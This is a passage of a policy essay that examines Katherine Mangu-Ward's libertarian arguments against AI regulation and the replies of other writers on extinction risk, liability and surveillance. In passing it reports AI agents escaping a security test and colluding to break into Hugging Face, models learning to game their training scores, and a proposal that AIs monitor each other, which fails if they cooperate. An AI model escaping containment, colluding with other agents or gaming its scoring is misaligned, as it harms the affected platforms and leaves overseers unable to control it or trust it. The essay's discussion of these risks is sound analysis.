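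Regulation did add to the cost, though researchers disagree about how much. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. A defender of Mangu-Ward could reply that changing rules caused some of the extra supervision. But Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, brought its costs down over several decades by repeatedly building similar designs. Stable rules seem to raise costs much less than rules that change during construction.

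The comparison also exaggerates the effect of a short delay on AI. A utility with a half-built reactor pays interest for years before it sells any electricity, but an AI company waiting 30 days for a review can keep selling its previous model.

### Rules for finding out

If nobody knows how AI will turn out, one sensible response is to gather more information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to get permission before releasing a model or depends on legislators predicting the future correctly. Mangu-Ward's argument is good against politicians who think they know where AI is going, but much weaker against rules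 meant to keep them informed.

Libertarians reply that an agency that collects reports will soon find reasons to ask for more power, and that companies may learn to write reports that satisfy lawyers but inform nobody. They also argue that if every state sets its own deadlines and definitions, companies will have to comply with dozens of different sets. Marcus made a similar point at the hearing, although he favours regulation. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered his officials to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with his policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). The cost to small companies is less of a concern here, since the main duties in both states fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

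There is little evidence yet of what either law has achieved, and California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. SB 53 has not visibly slowed the companies down. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, released its Astra model eight months after the law took effect, and its president thought the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

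Lawsuits need even less foresight, because courts act only after somebody has been hurt. Hawley suggested at the hearing that Congress simply let people sue AI companies, and libertarians have often preferred this to regulation. But Mangu-Ward lists "increased liability for developers" among the mandates she objects to, without explaining why.

### Half of every big AI company

Her *Reason* essay of July 2026, *No One Can Control the Future*, criticizes a bolder proposal by Sanders. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in *The New York Times* on 1 June, he argued that companies built AI out of humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying. He proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the largest of them, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and eventually pay dividends to every American, much as Alaska does with its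 oil money. The government would also get votes and half the seats on each board, so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens.

Mangu-Ward calls this the worst idea Sanders has ever had. She compares it to President Obama's 2012 remark "you didn't build that", which she takes to mean that the state has a claim on any business that uses its roads and schools. She argues that every inventor borrows from earlier ones and that "influence does not create ownership". Her argument is persuasive, because Alaska could sell its oil as the owner, but the United States government does not own the world's books. If an AI company copied a novel illegally, it owes the novelist, and giving shares to the Treasury doesn't compensate the novelist.

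She also objects that the plan depends on "a fantasy of certainty" about the companies' future, citing Facebook as an example. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to treat the big technology platforms as utilities, and the Federal Trade Commission later sued Facebook as a monopoly. Meanwhile the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, and the commission lost its case in November 2025. She writes that if Washington had turned Facebook into a regulated utility, it might have made the company's dominance permanent.

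The example is more complicated than she suggests. Many of those teenagers were on Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, and the purchase was one of the commission's complaints. Warren also wanted to split the companies up, which would not have frozen them in place.

The financial half of Sanders's plan doesn't require much certainty either. Somebody who doesn't know which AI company will win can buy shares in all of them, and Newsday (2026) reported that under his bill any new company that grew large enough would pay the tax too. Mangu-Ward's objection applies to the other half, the power to block decisions, because a government director has to judge whether a particular decision will turn out badly. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share Senator Sanders's worry about billionaires and don't oppose a public fund outright,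 but they too think there are better ways to reach his goals.

Her argument is stronger when she asks who would use the power. Trump's administration had already turned federal grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and secured a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gave it unusual influence over the company's operations. "The right calls it national security," she writes. "The left calls it democracy." In early June Sacks warned that government ownership of AI companies could end in something like China's social credit system. Later that day Trump said he would talk to the companies about a federal "partnership" for the benefit of the American people, Fortune (2026) reported. Sanders's bill gives the votes to an independent commission of seven, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so Trump would have nominated all seven if it had passed in 2026.

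Sanders went further on 3 September, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his call for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Mangu-Ward's essay came out two months earlier, so it doesn't address the bill. "A fantasy of certainty" would be a poor reply to it, because Sanders's stated reason for the ban is that the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control. People can worry about that without knowing which company will win.

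## What dangers does she concede, and how did others respond?

Mangu-Ward took the fear of losing control of AI more seriously in conversation than in her editorials. In February 2024 she conceded, as a joke, that AI might fire the nuclear missiles and turn everybody into "gray goo", and she left it to the rapper Snoop Dogg to explain the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Two months later she told Sellgren that three worries deserved consideration: that AI might kill everybody, that governments might use it to watch their citizens, and that the people building it seemed frightened of it.

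### The cost of being afraid

Her rule for any new technology is to look carefully at "the opportunity cost of our fear". Under this rule, anyone who can tell a story about AI going wrong should also tell one about AI going right, and then weigh the two. She admits that people would probably misjudge which is more likely. But she thinks evolution has made stories of doom unusually compelling, so deliberately imagining the benefits helps to correct a bias.

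The FDA's caution made American heart patients wait years for beta blockers that Europeans could already get. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Kevin Hassett's remark about approving AI like a drug, cites estimates that the delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

Mangu-Ward also thinks that people always believe the newest technology is uniquely dangerous, and that with AI "this time it's not different". They get used to the technologies of their youth and forget what came before. Office workers hate email, she said, but they forget how hard it used to be to get a group together. She recommends experience as a way to reduce fear. In her view, a supporter of gun control who visits a shooting range almost always comes away less afraid, and anyone who has let Gmail finish a sentence has already used AI and found it harmless.

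This explains well why people undervalue email, but it doesn't show that AI is like email. If AI is heading for Vinge's Singularity, the subject of her own editor's note, then this time is different, and earlier technologies are a poor guide. Using Gmail for an afternoon can't teach anyone what a much more capable system would do. The people who build AI have the most experience with it, and she says herself that some of them are scared.

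### A very small chance of killing everybody

She associates the fear of extinction with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. As she tells it, the movement began by urging donors to buy mosquito nets instead of funding the opera, and part of it later studied threats to all of humanity. Mangu-Ward isn't fully convinced by its arguments about AI and doesn't think she is well equipped to judge them. But she accepts that even a very small chance of annihilation deserves serious thought, including about what people could do now to reduce it. She has little faith in anybody's answers so far and thinks many people who claim to have one are "full of beans".

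Her rule about opportunity cost is hard to apply to a danger like this. Suppose, using probabilities invented for illustration, that there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive, which amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. Suppose also that delaying AI by a year would cut the risk by a tenth, to 0.09%. On average, the delay would save 820,000 lives. But if AI would have prevented one in twenty of the world's roughly 60 million deaths that year, 3 million people would die because of the delay, and Mangu-Ward would be right that fear does more harm.

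Now suppose the risk is 10%, and the delay again cuts it by a tenth. It saves 82 million lives on average and still costs 3 million. The two sides balance when the risk is a little under 0.4%. So the verdict turns on a probability that, by Mangu-Ward's own account, people are likely to get wrong. (The sum also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, which many effective altruists consider the greater loss.)

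She replies that people have faced similar fears before, over global warming and nuclear weapons. She thinks others overstated both problems and that many of the precautions were "wasted effort or counterproductive", though she acknowledges that lots of people would disagree. American biofuel law is one example from climate policy. It requires fuel companies to blend biofuels, mostly corn ethanol, into petrol, partly to reduce emissions. In a 2022 paper in *PNAS*, Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that the corn ethanol was probably worse for the climate than the petrol it replaced.

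Nuclear weapons fit her argument less well. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. That precaution cost little, and nobody would call it wasted. More generally, when a feared disaster doesn't happen, it is often hard to tell whether people exaggerated the danger or their precautions worked.

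### Governments that can finally read their files

Mangu-Ward calls her worry about surveillance "the Ron Bailey concern", after her colleague. Governments hold far more data than officials could ever sort through, which she thinks has protected people's privacy, but AI can sort it. She points to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and says Bailey is almost certainly right to fear something similar in America.

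Sellgren wondered whether officials would be too slow and clumsy to make much use of AI. Mangu-Ward agreed that a state trying to watch everybody would do it badly, but called this "the coldest comfort". Clumsy surveillance can still hurt people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he hadn't committed, because face-recognition software had matched the shoplifter to Williams's old driving-licence photo.

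She said she wasn't sure how to solve the problem. Yet libertarians have a more obvious remedy for this danger than for the others, which is to limit the state. A week before the interview, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The bill died in the Senate. Such a law restricts what officials may do with data and leaves AI companies free to build what they like, so her objections to regulating AI hardly apply to it, though politicians would still have to vote for it.

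### When the builders are frightened

Mangu-Ward's biggest reservation was that some of the leading figures in AI "seem scared of their own creation". She didn't care what scared Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate's Democrats, because she thought he knew nothing about AI. But she was inclined to listen when people who work on AI said the risks were real. Still, she didn't think their fear settled the matter. She concluded that companies should release AI responsibly and that the public should forgive their mistakes, such as when Google's Gemini model drew a multi-ethnic German army for the Second World War. Forgiveness is reasonable when a company can correct its mistake, but it wouldn't help if the mistake killed everybody.

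By late 2026, AI insiders had said much more about the dangers. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* connects that incident and others like it with calls from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow down. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Robby Soave reported in Reason that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everybody and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

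In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring.

The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected on 4 December that the score misses much of what makes models capable and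 is easy to game.

Other insiders do not appear frightened in public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both rejected the case for new regulation in September, according to *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026). Zuckerberg argued that the market will punish carelessness because customers won't use agents that misbehave and companies whose systems cause harm will face lawsuits. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on security and safety. Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, was by then among those calling the alarm a "psyop", or manufactured panic.

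Mangu-Ward advises listening to insiders but doesn't say which ones to believe. Some have obvious motives. Huang sells chips that could go unsold in a slowdown, and limits might protect Altman's company from competitors that are catching up. Coxon is harder to accuse of rent seeking because he gave up his job, although his resignation is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. Several of the frightened insiders work for or run companies that would also have to slow down.

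The proposal by Altman and Brockman asks companies to set the limits and leaves Congress out, but it could still end up under the control of the politicians Mangu-Ward wants to keep away from AI. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so they might need an exemption from the government. They would also want some way to restrain companies that hadn't signed. Nolan reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere had already warned in September that a safety regime run by a few dominant companies could become "a cartel by any other name", particularly with an antitrust exemption.

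### Who responded to her?

Few people are known to have responded in print to Mangu-Ward's own pieces on AI. The longest response is the interview, which Liberty Fund, a foundation devoted to the ideas of a free society, published on its Adam Smith website. Sellgren, the interviewer, was an ally who suggested that fears of extinction and surveillance both reflected an "impending doom bias" and wished for an army of optimists. She challenged Mangu-Ward on one point, asking why AI leaders who say they are afraid keep building the technology.

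The R Street Institute listed Mangu-Ward's February 2024 editorial on its "In the News" page. It reproduced the passage in which she quotes R Street's own Adam Thierer, so the listing is closer to publicity than a reply. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, write that libertarians "quickly aligned against the idea" of licensing AI, citing 2023 work by Bailey and by Thierer with Neil Chilson. Her editorial appeared at the end of 2023, about seven months after the Senate hearing that started the argument.

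No readers' letters about her AI pieces are known. The editorial had drawn 75 comments on *Reason*'s website by early 2026, but she would call that a poor measure of its reception. She told Sellgren that the staff used to assume a blog post with many comments must be good, until better traffic data showed that the number of comments had no relation to how many people had read a post, much less liked it.

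### Where other libertarians stand

Libertarians and writers with similar views discussed the same dangers without addressing her. Several appeared in her magazine's June 2024 issue, in the symposium *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024).

The economist Robin Hanson was much less worried than Mangu-Ward about being overtaken. He argued that people evolved to fight rivals, who compete with them for resources, but to indulge descendants, even those who grow more powerful and hold different values. Machines cleverer than people didn't exist yet and would inherit much of human culture, so Hanson counted them as descendants and opposed enslaving them in advance. But parents expect their children to outlive them, not to kill them. The comparison also works best if the machines arrive gradually and long after everyone now alive has died, and Christiano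 was talking about the next three years.

David Brin, a physicist and novelist, wanted AI systems to watch one another. People already restrain the powerful by setting them against each other, as when each side in a lawsuit hires a lawyer. Brin would give every AI a separate identity and reward it with electricity or memory for exposing its rivals' faults. His plan doesn't need a regulator smarter than the AIs, so it should appeal to anyone who shares Mangu-Ward's doubts about politicians. But it fails if the AIs cooperate instead, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

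The lawyer Mike Godwin pointed to a free market that had gone badly, medicine in the early 19th century. Anybody could sell medical treatment, he wrote, and patients rarely knew enough to tell a good doctor from a quack. The profession responded with codes of ethics, and Godwin wanted AI to have such a code before society decided whether to regulate it. Deirdre McCloskey, whom Mangu-Ward admires, took the opposite view and extended the argument that "this time it's not different" further than Mangu-Ward does. McCloskey considers a phrase book a kind of artificial intelligence because it does work that normally takes a human mind, and she says the same of a bow and arrow.

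Zach Weissmueller, a producer at *Reason* who contributed alongside Brin and colleagues, shares Mangu-Ward's view of nuclear power but draws a different lesson about liability. He proposes light regulation and strict liability, which requires whoever causes harm to pay for it even if they were not careless. Mangu-Ward objects to more liability for developers, but the two may disagree less than that suggests, because Weissmueller is thinking of people who abuse AI, who are not always its developers.

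In January 2026, *Reason* published its most detailed argument against the fear that AI will cause human extinction, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. In it, Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies "grow" AI by training it and so can't fully specify its goals. They argue that a machine cleverer than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with and remove anyone who interfered. They want governments to stop the research and, if necessary, bomb data centres that continue it.

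Chilson objected that they define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, which assumes the conclusion. Google Maps, for example, predicts traffic but can't drive the car. Language models, he wrote, only predict, and the parts that let them set goals and act are conventional software that engineers design and understand. He also pointed out that markets predict and steer without anyone fully understanding them, and have made people rich. Finally, he argued that economies and ecosystems are too complex for even a superintelligence to forecast, so it could never control them completely.

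He was right that the book's remedies are extreme and that a claim of inevitable extinction needs more support than thought experiments. His account of the technology was weaker. Companies now train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which means much of the planning happens inside the trained network, and the attack on Hugging Face was hard to describe as prediction without steering. The comparison with markets is also flawed. As Mangu-Ward told Sellgren, "The free market is made of people," and this is a large part of why it tends to give people what they want. A species can also do terrible damage to an ecosystem without being able to forecast it, as people have repeatedly shown. Paul Jacob, a libertarian columnist, was glad to read the review but remained wary of AI in *Everyone Dies?*.

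In his article of 11 September, Soave was more generous to the people raising the alarm. He thought they were wrong but mostly sincere, and he told AI's supporters to stop accusing them of a conspiracy. He conceded that if the risk of extinction were above 10%, most people would not want the companies to go on. But he asked how Hubinger had arrived at that number, and whether he had weighed the risk against the millions of lives a superintelligence might save. Here Soave was following Mangu-Ward's rule. His first question is a good one, but the second is weaker, because a 10% chance of killing everybody comes to 820 million expected deaths.

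Other *Reason* writers were less conciliatory that month. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. In *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026), Steven Greenhut expected that measures to slow AI would produce little besides lawsuits.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, shares most of Mangu-Ward's outlook but still wants some rules. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy". He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. But he wants the state to help manage catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power plants.

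One of Ball's reasons is economic. If a criminal used Anthropic's model to do $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic was worth $800 billion, a lawsuit could recover no more than $800 billion. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent the other $4.2 trillion of damage. This is a serious problem for Weissmueller's strict liability and for Zuckerberg's confidence in lawsuits. Ball's other main reason is political. He is sure that the national-security agencies will step in once they see what AI can do, and he fears they will try to keep it for themselves. Libertarians who deny the danger will have no say in how that happens. He would rather set up private institutions now, to stand between the government and the companies and limit what officials can demand.

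Ball's critics doubt that he would support an actual law. A LawAI writer who is also sceptical of AI regulation in general complains that people like Ball endorse rules against catastrophes in principle and then oppose the bills. Ball had criticised California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 and which was stricter than its successor, SB 53.

*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* proposes that a developer whose product might kill everybody pay for that risk in advance through liability insurance, because nobody could collect afterwards. Libertarians generally agree that people should pay for the harm they do to others, and the essay treats limited liability, which caps what a company's owners can lose, as a subsidy for taking risks.

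The price of the insurance would depend on the same unknown probability as Mangu-Ward's rule. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, insuring against a 0.1% chance of extinction would cost $82 trillion. That is most of the world's annual output, so the insurance would amount to a ban. At a one-in-a-billion chance, it would cost $82 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.
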